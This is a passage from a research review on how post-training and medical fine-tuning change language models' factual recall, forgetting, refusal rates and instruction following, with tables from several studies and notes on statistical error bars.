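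The peak in forgetting at 14 billion weights seems to come mostly from the base model. Corrected for guessing, the four base models scored 47.3, 58.4, 76.9 and 69.4 on the knowledge tests, so the 14B model had the most to lose. The tuned versions scored 55.8, 52.5, 57.9 and 61.3, with no peak at 14B. Dividing forgetting by the base score doesn't support the claim about size either, because the shares are about 14%, 26%, 30% and 22%.

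Noise may also explain part of the improvement with model size elsewhere. A stronger model guesses on fewer questions, so fewer of its answers can flip by chance. Under the simple assumption of guessing among four options, the noise left after the correction falls from 4.3% to 3.1% as accuracy rises from 73% to 85%.

#### How much of the mathematics gain is new ability?

Harmon and colleagues think the gains mostly reflect better elicitation, meaning that the tuned models could use their stored knowledge when given a plain prompt. The way the models were tested supports this. MMLU supplies most of the multiple-choice mathematics and all but one of the science tests. On MMLU, the base models answered without writing out any reasoning, while the tuned models reasoned first. Some of the gain in these groups must therefore come from reasoning before answering.

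The base models' scores for written mathematics also look too low. The 7B base model averaged 12.8% on six tests, including MATH500. Wu and colleagues had measured 67.6% for the same model on MATH500 alone, with only the question as the prompt. If the six tests count equally, a score that high would leave an average of less than 2% for the other five. Qwen2.5-Math, which had further pretraining on a large amount of mathematics, scored only 10.3%, below the general model it came from. A prompt that failed to draw out the base models' ability is a more likely explanation than a real decline.

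### Answers marked wrong for their format

Some of the answers counted as lost were correct but in the wrong format. Harmon and colleagues read individual responses and found that some models trained on code stored the right answer in a variable and printed it, so the grading software could not find it. Other models replied with a number from the list of options when the prompt asked for its letter. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct often ignored the prompt and sometimes produced stray text in several languages. It lost 21.4% of its answers and gained 6.7%, by far the worst result among the models trained for reasoning from a base model.

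The prompt asked for a last line such as "Answer: B", without extra punctuation, asterisks, lowercase letters or trailing spaces, because the standard software could otherwise miss the answer.

To keep format errors from counting as lost knowledge, the researchers used another language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to extract the answers. This made Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct less of an outlier but left the overall pattern the same. That suggests format errors don't explain the pattern, although the extracting model was shown the correct answer and may have read it into unclear responses. In a separate trial without worked examples, the models pretrained further on code appeared to forget far more than they did with examples, but much of that apparent loss was again due to format errors.

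### Other kinds of training from the same start

The next table compares models that several developers trained from the same base model, some with general instruction tuning and others on reasoning. The two models marked "R1 Distill" were trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek R1, and QwQ is the Qwen team's own reasoning model.

| Base model | Finished model | Lost | Gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
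| Qwen2.5-32B | Instruct | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1 Distill | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruct | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | R1 Distill | 9.3 | 15.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | OpenMath2 | 28.8 | 4.2 |

Training on reasoning brought larger gains than general instruction tuning and slightly smaller losses overall. The extra gains were mostly in mathematics and logic, and QwQ gained 54.8% of the written mathematics answers. QwQ still lost 15.7% in culture, and the Llama model trained on R1's reasoning lost 29.0%.

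OpenMath2 is the exception. Its developers trained it only on mathematics problems, and it lost half of its culture answers and a third of its knowledge answers. The paper lists it among models that started from an instruction-tuned version, but its starting scores are identical to those of the Llama base model. Narrow training on code had a similar but milder effect. Compared with the instruction-tuned model it started from, NVIDIA's 7B code-reasoning model lost 17.7% of its answers and gained 6.7%. OpenThinker2, a 32B model trained on a wider range of reasoning problems, lost 2.9% and gained 5.3%. It is also much larger, so its better result can't be attributed to the range of data alone.

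Light training on reasoning changed little outside mathematics. The s1.1 models are instruction-tuned Qwen models trained further on a small set of worked solutions. The largest lost 3.9% of its answers overall and gained 6.2%, while on written mathematics it lost 1.4% and gained 32.2%. Because the Qwen models could already follow instructions, better instruction following is less likely to explain the gain in mathematics.

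Harmon and colleagues saw no systematic difference between SFT and reinforcement learning on reasoning, but the models in the two groups also differed in data and starting point. Averaging the weights of a model before and after training did not reliably prevent forgetting.

Further pretraining on a specialist subject also makes models lose answers. The Qwen2.5-Coder base models lost between 6.4% and 8.0% of the general models' answers, about as many as instruction-tuned models lost, and gained only 4.2% to 6.2%. Qwen2.5-Math lost 12.9% overall and 20.0% in liberal arts, and gained 6.3%. The amount of forgetting after instruction tuning is therefore not unusual, and instruction tuning usually brings more gains to offset it. Many laboratory studies of continual learning, in which researchers train a model on one narrow task after another, have reported much more forgetting.

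### Changes during training

Comparing only the first and last checkpoints still misses answers that a model loses and then recovers. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracks the success rate on each question between successive checkpoints and adds up the rises and falls separately. If the success rate on a question goes from 80% to 30% and back to 80%, the fall and the rise each total 50 points and cancel out in the overall change.

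A model can also keep losing correct answers after its accuracy stops rising. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) tracked Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an image-and-text model, during reinforcement learning. Its accuracy levelled off after roughly 100 steps, but the number of questions it had once solved and now got wrong kept rising.

That count can rise through chance alone. If a model always has a 50% chance of solving a question, then after one earlier attempt there is a 25% chance that it has solved the question before and fails now. After nine earlier attempts, the chance is almost 50%, although the model is no worse. The study's other measure is more convincing because a question counts as mastered only if several sampled answers are all correct. A later drop to 12 correct answers out of 16 then shows a partial loss that a single answer could easily miss.

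### Putting an error bar on a change

Since both versions of a model answer the same questions, the error bar should use the difference on each question: $-1$ for a lost answer, $+1$ for a gained one and 0 for no change. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired method for comparing models. For right-or-wrong questions, the standard error of the net change is approximately

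$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{F + BT - (BT-F)^2}{N}}$$

The formula needs the original counts, before any correction for guessing. Suppose that, on 500 questions, a model loses the correct answer on 8% and gains it on 6%. The net fall is 2 points, with a standard error of $\sqrt{(0.14-0.0004)/500}$, or about 1.7 points. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 5.3 points to a rise of 1.3, so the fall could easily be chance. At the same rates of change, a 2-point fall would need about 1,340 questions to reach the usual significance threshold.

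Ignoring the pairing would make the result look even less certain. If the two scores were 80% and 78%, treating them as if they came from different sets of questions would give a standard error of 2.6 points for the difference. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of one model's score. For a score of 80% on 500 questions, that would be 1.8 points, close to the figure in the example.

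Asking each question many times also makes it easier to detect a difference between two models. Wang found that variation in models' answers to the same question usually adds more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does. On HumanEval, which has only 164 programming problems, two models scoring near 50% must differ by about 11 points for an unpaired test to detect the difference. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging many answers per question lowers it to between 2 and 4.

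Measuring forgetting requires a second run of the unchanged model as well as an error bar, because noise can push the net change up or down but can only add to the number of lost answers. In the example, if the unchanged model would lose 5% on a second run, most of the 8% loss is noise, even though its standard error of 1.2 points seems to put it far above zero.

Harmon and colleagues' error margins are standard deviations between repeated runs, so they don't account for the chance involved in which questions are on the test. For the 14B Qwen2.5 model, they report 14.0% culture forgetting, with a margin of 0.1. The two culture tasks have about 500 questions between them, so a different sample of questions could easily move the figure by 1.5 points. The error is larger still when questions are related, as with the story questions in the knowledge group, which share passages. Miller found that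 accounting for this tripled the standard error on DROP, where many questions also share a passage.

Nearly 30 pairs of models and nine groups of questions give about 250 net changes, and around a dozen of these would pass a 5% significance test even if post-training had no effect. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows how to account for this when comparing several models on the same questions.

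The culture loss is too large and too consistent for that explanation. The 32B Qwen2.5 model's culture score fell by a net 12.2 points (standard error about 2), and culture scores fell in all nine instruction-tuned models. But all nine answered the same 500 or so questions, and eight belong to the Qwen2.5 family, so these results are weak evidence about culture beyond sport and film.

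## Recall of facts after fine-tuning

Harmon and colleagues' mixed "knowledge" tests do not show whether post-training makes a model forget facts. A score on a direct test of recall can change because training added facts to the weights, removed some, or changed when the model states the facts it has. So far, the TriviaQA and PopQA results show little sign of the improvement in recall that the suspected tradeoff assumes.

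### Declining to answer

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions, guesses on the other 40 and gets 10 of those right. Developers then train it to say that it doesn't know whenever it is unsure.

| Behaviour | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, of all questions | Right, of questions attempted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always answers | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70% | 70% |
| Declines when unsure | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60% | 100% |

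The model has the same facts in its weights in both rows. Its score falls by 10 points if the test counts all questions and rises by 30 if the test counts only attempted ones. Some measures of factual accuracy give a refusal full marks. We therefore need the number of refusals as well as the score to tell whether recall has changed.

### Training on facts the model does not know

The example answers used in SFT, written by people or stronger models, can contain facts that the model in training has not learned. Several researchers had suspected that training a model to imitate such answers teaches it to hallucinate, or present false statements as fact. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a controlled experiment.

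One of their questions, which asks where Benedict is located, shows how this could happen. The answer is Hubbard County, but the base model's guesses included Louisiana, New Mexico and Texas. During SFT, the loss on this example falls only if the model gives "Hubbard County" a higher probability. Nothing in the model's weights links the two names, so training has to store a new link or make the model more likely to name a place without one. None of the training examples shows the model declining to answer. When a user later asks about another unfamiliar town, the model may name a county just as confidently.

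Gekhman and colleagues used PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, and questions made from a public database of facts. To test which facts the model could already recall, they asked each question with 10 different sets of worked examples. For each set, they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled answers. They called a fact "unknown" if none of these 170 answers was right (36% of facts), "highly known" if the most likely answer was right every time (24%), and "maybe known" if it was right only sometimes (23%). For the remaining 17%, the most likely answer was never right, but at least one random sample was.

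The researchers then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The test questions covered other facts, so the model couldn't have learned the answers during fine-tuning.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When training stopped at the best validation score, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown examples did almost no harm because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all. With half the examples unknown, test accuracy fell from 43.0% at the early stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes. Across all the runs, a simple formula predicted accuracy well:

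$$\text{Accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,K - 8.3\,U$$

$K$ is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model now answers correctly, and $U$ is the same share for unknown facts. If a training set contains only unknown facts and the model learns all of them, the formula predicts an accuracy of 28.6%, compared with a measured 25.8%.

Training on unknown facts also reduced the model's recall of facts it had known well. In the run with only unknown facts, accuracy on highly known test facts fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes. Accuracy could fall even on kinds of questions that were absent from the training data. For example, training on the locations of unfamiliar places could lower accuracy on questions about who founded a company.

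Fifty passes is more than most developers would use. But early stopping is harder with a mixture of many tasks, since each may have a different best stopping point.

Training only on "maybe known" facts gave the best overall accuracy, 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for highly known facts. Nearly all of the difference came from test facts that the model only sometimes got right. SFT can therefore improve recall of facts that are already in the weights.

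The researchers also tried replacing the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all test questions, right answers fell from 43.0% to 36%, and wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%. Unlike the model in the invented example, this one lost some right answers and still made mistakes.

### Learned guessing or interference

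A habit of guessing explains why a model answers when it should decline, but it explains less well why a model would start to miss facts it used to get right almost every time. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises earlier findings that point to both this habit and a second effect. Fine-tuned models answer unfamiliar questions much as they answered the unknown examples in training, and they also become more likely to give newly learned answers where they don't belong.

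Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, argue that the main cause of the loss is interference, in which learning a new fact disturbs similar ones. They first reproduced the loss in newer models. When they trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, its accuracy on other well-known facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown ones. When they trained it on known facts alone, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

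Next they invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. Its accuracy on real places dropped by 39 points after it learned a million name-like places, but by at most 4 points after it learned a million codes. Names with one or two pieces replaced by code fragments caused intermediate losses.

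A simple model of memory shows why similarity would matter. Suppose the network stores each fact as a link between an internal representation of the subject, $k$, and an answer. A training step on a new subject $n$ with answer $a$ then changes the score of any answer $y$ for an old subject $h$ by about

$$\delta_y(h) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\ u_a - \bar u\rangle\,\langle k_n,\ k_h\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $u_y$ is the direction in the network's output that favours answer $y$, and $\bar u$ is the average of those directions under the model's current prediction. The angle brackets measure overlap. "Bergadena" overlaps heavily with "Milan", so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes Milan towards Greece. A random code overlaps little with any real city.

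Kaplan and colleagues see this as evidence against learned guessing, because both conditions trained the model to answer questions about things it didn't know. But the model could have learned to guess only when a question names something that looks like a town. Gekhman and colleagues also found harm on quite different kinds of question, which confusion between similar names doesn't easily explain. Learned guessing and confusion between names probably both contribute.

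To limit interference, Kaplan and colleagues saved a copy of the model after one pass on known facts, then added a KL penalty for moving away from the copy's predictions. This reduced the loss of old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as before. Updating only the attention layers, which carry information between tokens, protected old facts about as well, but the model learned just 1% of the new ones.

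### Ordinary instruction data

Few developers fine-tune on thousands of obscure facts, so Kaplan and colleagues repeated the test with 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. They measured instruction following with AlpacaEval after four passes through the data, and factual accuracy at the end of training.

| Qwen2.5-1.5B | AlpacaEval | Accuracy on held-out facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
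| Base model | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary SFT | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| SFT with the KL penalty | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| SFT of attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

All three kinds of training improved instruction following. Ordinary SFT slightly lowered recall, while the two gentler methods raised it by 3 to 4 points. These results come from one small model, but they show that better instruction following can come with either better or worse recall.

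Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, had reached a bleaker conclusion. They tuned Llama 2 and other base models on between 1,000 and 326,000 examples. Some runs updated all the weights, and others used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. For every token in a tuned model's answer, they checked how likely the base model was to choose it given the same preceding text. LoRA models mostly chose the token the base model ranked most likely and differed mainly at the start of sentences, while fully tuned models differed throughout.

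The fully tuned models' answers were also less factual, according to GPT-4 and expert human raters. A LoRA model tuned on 1,000 examples did better than a fully tuned model trained on 326,000. When a fully tuned model got a detail wrong, the detail often came from a training example on a similar topic. Ghosh and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning adds no knowledge and that full tuning degrades existing knowledge.

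Later work supports the finding about borrowed details, which interference would produce, but gives less support to LoRA as a safeguard. In Kaplan and colleagues' test with unknown facts, LoRA and several other ways of limiting changes to the weights left accuracy on known facts between 78% and 84%, compared with 78% for ordinary SFT and 91% with the KL penalty. LoRA may protect old facts only when the model learns few new ones. Ghosh and colleagues also rated whole answers without checking which facts each base model could recall, so their models may have made more ambitious claims rather than lost knowledge.

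### Matching the answers to the model's knowledge

If unknown facts cause the harm, developers could remove them from the example answers. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, did this for about 3,500 conversations from OpenAssistant, a public instruction dataset. Their method, Recall Rewrite, has four steps:

1. A stronger model splits each example answer into separate claims.
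2. It writes five questions about each factual claim, and the base model answers each question twice.
3. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get an answer that contradicts it.
4. The stronger model rewrites the example without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains.

For Qwen3-4B, about 79% of the factual claims passed. Becker and colleagues fine-tuned the base model separately on the original and the rewritten answers, then asked each version to describe 500 varied subjects (WildHalu) and write biographies of 500 people.

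| Result | WildHalu: original / rewritten | Biographies: original / rewritten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusals | 2 / 55 | 4 / 252 |
| Supported claims | 8,059 / 6,157 | 5,061 / 2,561 |
| Share of claims supported | 76.6% / 84.2% | 36.0% / 56.2% |
| FActScore | 74.4 / 84.1 | 34.1 / 76.4 |

FActScore is the average share of supported claims per answer, with refusals counted as fully supported. That scoring accounts for much of the 42-point gain on biographies. Excluding refusals, the average would be about 52% for the rewritten version and 34% for the original. The people the rewritten version still described were probably better known, which may explain some of the remaining gap. As the model became more cautious, unsupported claims in the biographies fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000, but supported claims also fell by half, so users learned less from it.

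Becker and colleagues also varied the share of known claims while keeping the same number of answers and refusals in the training data. With only known claims, the model refused 214 biographies. With half known and half unknown it refused 13, and with only unknown claims it refused 4. Since every version had seen 302 refusals in training, the difference must come from the other answers. This is good evidence that asserting unknown claims in training discourages a model from declining. However, the share of supported claims was almost the same with half known claims as with none, so the effect was not the straight line that Gekhman and colleagues had found. (The answers also contained fewer claims when the researchers kept fewer known ones.)

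Some of the new refusals were mistakes. On a test that mixes real questions with questions about things that don't exist, the rewritten version declined 79% of the latter, up from 51%, but the share of its refusals that were justified fell from 68% to 63%.

General ability fell slightly, from an average of 69.8 to 68.9 across tests of code, mathematics, instruction following and common misconceptions. The instruction-following score fell by 3.2 points because the model refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing. It did as well as before on the prompts it answered. The mathematics score fell by 2.3 points, and none of the errors was a refusal.

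Later stages of post-training can similarly increase refusals. Becker and colleagues tested the 7B Olmo 3 Instruct model after each stage. It refused to write 9 biographies after SFT, 200 after DPO and 229 after RL with verifiable rewards, and the share of its claims that were supported rose from 31% to 52%. On the broader WildHalu test, that share hardly changed.

### Rewarding recall directly

Post-training can also make a model better at producing facts it already has. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained three instruction-tuned models with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers to factual questions. The models had to answer without reasoning first. The researchers removed test questions about any fact that appeared in training.

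| Accuracy before → after | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5 → 69.9 | 30.2 → 46.4 | 23.5 → 31.4 | 5.4 → 4.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 54.9 → 65.9 | 22.8 → 36.9 | 21.1 → 27.5 | 3.6 → 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.4 → 59.9 | 21.4 → 34.1 | 17.0 → 22.3 | 4.2 → 3.9 |

Repeated sampling suggests that most of the facts were already in the models before this training, and that training moved correct answers from unlikely to most likely. On Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, the models did about as well with one or two attempts after training as with 16 or 32 before it. With 256 attempts, the original models nearly caught up.

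The gains were smaller for rare facts. On PopQA, which includes many little-known people and works, ordinary SFT on the same data achieved most of the improvement, reaching 29.5% for Llama and 22.1% for Qwen. No method improved results on SimpleQA, which is harder still. Yang and colleagues argue that this is because a model that almost never answers correctly gets almost no reward to learn from.

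Part of the improvement may also come from learning what kind of answer a test expects. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on TriviaQA questions. Its score rose by 27.1 points when answers had to match the key exactly, but by only 9.9 points when another model first extracted the answer from its response. The second method measures recall better, and by that method the score on Natural Questions rose by 4.2 points, while the score on SimpleQA rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, which could be chance.

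Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, dispute the idea that reinforcement learning reduces recall. They trained Qwen3-8B on questions about rare facts that it couldn't answer, then tested it on questions about common facts, of different kinds, that it also couldn't answer. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 0% to 10.1%, while SFT on the same questions reached 1.0%. The starting score was zero because the researchers kept only questions that the model had missed three times. Without any training, the model might have answered a few correctly on a fourth try, but luck alone doesn't explain the gap between the two methods.

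These results don't contradict Olmo 3's falling PopQA score if reinforcement learning mainly improves what it rewards. None of the three studies tested RLHF.

### Reasoning before answering

Much of post-training now teaches models to reason at length, which can help them answer even questions that need no deduction. When Ma and Hewitt made GPT-OSS-20B skip its reasoning, its TriviaQA score fell from 60.1% to 45.2%.

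Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate facts that a model lacks from facts it has stored but can't recall. They gave 13 models the text that comes just before each of 2,150 facts in Wikipedia, and counted a fact as stored if the model could then supply it. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. When models trained to reason did so, they recalled 40% to 65% of the stored facts that they couldn't recall directly.

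Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of rare facts (those from the least visited pages) and 99.5% of popular facts (those from the most visited). Without reasoning, it recalled 63% of the rare facts it had stored and 85% of the popular ones. Reasoning raised recall by 20 percentage points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones.

The definitions of storage and recall exaggerate the gap between them. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, and the preceding text may have helped it guess. The fact counted as recalled only if the model correctly answered all four versions of a question, two of which asked about the fact in reverse. The gain from reasoning is more reliable because it was measured with the same four questions with and without reasoning.

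In experiments with Gemini 2.5 Flash, *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found two reasons why reasoning helps a model recall simple facts, such as someone's birthplace. First, the extra tokens give the network more computation before it answers, even if they mean nothing. Accuracy on SimpleQA Verified was 20.6% without reasoning, 26.2% when the researchers replaced the reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and 27.9% with ordinary reasoning. Second, recalling related facts helps the model reach the answer. The model couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal directly, but it succeeded after listing the first nine. Related facts mattered more when the model had many attempts at each question than when it had one, and meaningless text never matched real reasoning.

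A model can also invent the facts it lists. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of answers were right when all the checkable facts in the reasoning were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions probably produce both false facts and wrong answers, which would explain part of that gap. But the pattern persisted when the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Keeping only the attempts whose facts passed a web search check raised expected accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%.

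## Specialist knowledge in medicine, law, mathematics and code

Specialist work takes more than recalling facts. A doctor also has to calculate doses and risk scores, and give advice that other doctors would accept. A language model can be good at one of these and poor at another. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on a large set of medical benchmarks. The models averaged 78% on MedQA, which has questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, but 44% on MedCalc-Bench, which requires them to work out clinical values without a calculator.

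Whether general post-training lowers specialist ability is a separate question from whether further training on a specialist field lowers general ability and instruction following. Most of the evidence on both comes from medicine.

### Passing an exam and satisfying a doctor

Early research showed that high exam scores did not guarantee acceptable medical advice. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022) reports that Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM, scored 67.6% on MedQA, over 17 points above the previous best. But people who judged its written answers for accuracy and possible harm found important gaps. The researchers then used instruction prompt tuning, which learns extra input for the model without changing its weights. The resulting model, Med-PaLM, gave better answers than Flan-PaLM, but they were still worse than clinicians'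 answers.

Five months later, its successor Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5% on MedQA. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023) reports that, across 1,066 consumer questions, physicians preferred the model's answers to those written by other physicians on eight of nine criteria. Med-PaLM 2 also had a newer base model, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from tuning.

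### General post-training and specialist exams

In two early comparisons of OpenAI models, the version without human feedback did better. *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* (2022) tested Codex, a model pretrained on text and code, and a version of it tuned on human feedback. Codex scored up to 52.9% on US medical licensing questions and the tuned version up to 47.1%, although the tuned version's reasoning was more readable.

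*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that GPT-4's base model scored 3–5% higher than the released model across 14 medical datasets. In OpenAI's own tests, the released model also scored about 3 points lower than the base model on MKSAP, a set of questions for doctors. GPT-4 therefore probably did lose a few points in medicine, but neither comparison shows whether it lost knowledge or only became less likely to commit to an answer.

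The same loss did not appear in every field. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the score on the multiple-choice part of the LSAT, the US law school admission test, rose from 67% to 72%. That is weak evidence about law, because the LSAT tests reading and argument and requires no legal knowledge.

More recent open models show no general loss of specialist ability either. In Harmon and colleagues' comparison, tuned models answered more questions correctly overall than base models on tests that include medicine, and about as many on tests that include law. Base models did better on most of Munjal and colleagues' clinical calculations, but they were tested with a more generous sampling method. Tuning usually improves mathematics, but its effect on code is less certain, as Qwen3's losses on hard programming problems show.

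Old and new results may differ partly because recent tuned models often reason before answering. The resulting improvement in scores could easily hide a small loss of medical knowledge.

### Medical models against their parents

Developers usually make a medical model by training a general one further on medical text or questions. The general model, called the parent, may be a base model or an already tuned one. We need to know whether this training works before asking whether it weakens other abilities.

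In *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024) compared ten medical language models with the models they were adapted from. Developers often test both with a prompt that suits the medical model, so the researchers chose a prompt for each model separately. For prompts with worked examples, they tried up to 110 combinations of format and examples on questions outside the test set and kept the best. They then resampled the test questions 10,000 times to see which differences chance could explain. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the medical model was significantly better, not clearly different, or significantly worse.

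| Questions | Examples in the prompt | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical knowledge | none | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Medical knowledge | three | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Clinical notes | none | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes | three | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |

Medical training made models worse more often than it made them better, but many of the losses on medical knowledge came from how the answers were formatted. The grader looked for an exact match and marked a response wrong if it matched more than one option. When the researchers instead took the option letter with the highest probability, the share of losses fell to 14.6%, both with and without examples, and most comparisons showed no clear difference.

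Some of the gains also did not reflect better medical knowledge. Clinical-Camel-70B beat its parent, a base model, on seven of eight clinical-note tests when the prompt had no examples. Base models may not answer reliably without examples, and Clinical-Camel's training had included conversations. When the researchers repeated three of the tests with examples, Clinical-Camel beat its parent on none and did worse on two.

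Jeong and colleagues also fine-tuned both models in each pair on practice questions for each test. The medical models then still led by an average of 1.6 points on medical knowledge, but had no significant overall lead on clinical notes. A likely reason is that the parent models' pretraining data already included much of the same medical literature.

#### Newer medical models

Later medical models do better. Warner and colleagues ranked models by win rate, a weighted measure of how often each model beats the others. MedGemma, Google's medical version of Gemma 3, had a higher win rate than Gemma 3 at both 27 billion weights (50.2% versus 46.1%) and 4 billion (37.8% versus 32.1%). Medical models were more likely to ignore formatting instructions, so the grader accepted either the letter or the text of the right option, which makes it less likely that formatting errors affected the comparison.

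In *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Buskila (2026) found a similar advantage. With the same prompt and temperature, the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma scored 6.8 points higher than Gemma 3. Giving either model passages from a medical reference collection brought no significant gain. This suggests that looking up facts could not easily replace medical training.

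Results for another medical model, AntAngelMed, give less certain support. Warner and colleagues report win rates of 55.2% for AntAngelMed and 51.7% for its parent model in one place, but 48.9% and 48.7% in another.

A newer general model can also outperform a specialist. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), medical training improved two models by about 17% and 20% relative to the models they were built from, but Qwen3-8B, which had no medical adaptation, had the highest average score. That ranking would matter to a hospital choosing a model, but it is weak evidence of the effect of medical training because the models also differ in pretraining.

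#### Learning medicine by reinforcement

Most medical models are first trained on supervised examples. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *HuatuoGPT-3*, tried to skip that stage. This is difficult because a model that hardly ever suggests the right treatment gets almost no reward to learn from, which is also the problem with very rare facts.

An obvious remedy is to include a stronger model's answers among those that the reinforcement learning algorithm scores. Chen and colleagues show why this works poorly for new knowledge. Suppose the model gives the next token of the stronger model's answer a probability $p$. The pushes that raise the token's score in the two kinds of training are proportional to

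$$\text{SFT: } 1-p \qquad\qquad \text{reinforcement learning: } A\,p\,(1-p)$$

where $A$ is the answer's advantage, a measure of how much better its reward is than that of the other answers. If $A$ is 1 and $p$ is 0.001, the push from reinforcement learning is a thousandth as strong. The model learns least from the tokens it knows least about.

The researchers demonstrated the problem with an invented drug, AHA-Medicine, which appeared only in the stronger model's answers. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model never learned to produce the name, and adding the stronger model's answers barely helped. SFT taught it the name, but further reinforcement learning did not teach it to recognise the drug as fictional, even though doing so would have earned a higher reward. The researchers' method taught the model to do both. It strengthens updates that favour unlikely tokens and drops the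 stronger model's answer once the model being trained can match it.

They then trained a medical model on 20,000 examples and tested it on HealthBench, which grades open-ended health conversations against criteria that physicians wrote. Their method scored 67.2, compared with 64.5 for SFT followed by reinforcement learning and 59.8 for reinforcement learning alone. A model can therefore gain specialist skill without a separate SFT stage, but it still needs examples from a stronger model to do so efficiently.

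### What medical training costs

Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026), in *MeditronFO*, measured both what medical fine-tuning improved and what it worsened. They fine-tuned six general models on about 534,000 medical questions with answers written by OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. Five were already full chat models, and the sixth, OLMo-2, had been through supervised fine-tuning. The last row of the table shows Google's MedGemma, which has the same parent model as the Gemma model above it.

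| Model | Four medical exams: before → after | HealthBench: before → after | IFEval: before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apertus-70B | 50.6 → 55.9 | 39.4 → 49.3 | 63.4 → 42.9 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 52.1 → 57.0 | 26.6 → 41.6 | 69.3 → 71.9 |
| EuroLLM-22B | 53.0 → 53.2 | 39.9 → 43.5 | 71.2 → 65.6 |
| Apertus-8B | 46.5 → 49.8 | 26.0 → 42.1 | 70.1 → 38.6 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 44.6 → 44.4 | 18.7 → 34.0 | 59.2 → 41.6 |
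| Gemma-3-27B | 58.7 → 59.3 | 55.4 → 56.2 | 74.7 → 54.7 |
| MedGemma-27B | 58.7 → 66.0 | 55.4 → 54.8 | 74.7 → 73.4 |

Four of the six models lost between 17 and 32 points on IFEval, a test of instruction following. The models gained specialist skill but got worse at following instructions, which is the reverse of the suspected tradeoff.

How much instruction following a model loses depends on the training recipe. MedGemma gained the most on the medical exams and lost only 1.3 points on IFEval, which is within the test's margin of error. OLMo-2 gained almost 5 points on the exams with no loss on IFEval. When a Qwen model replaced gpt-oss as the source of the example answers, the two Apertus models recovered about a third of their IFEval losses. Part of the damage therefore came from the style of the example answers rather than their medical content.

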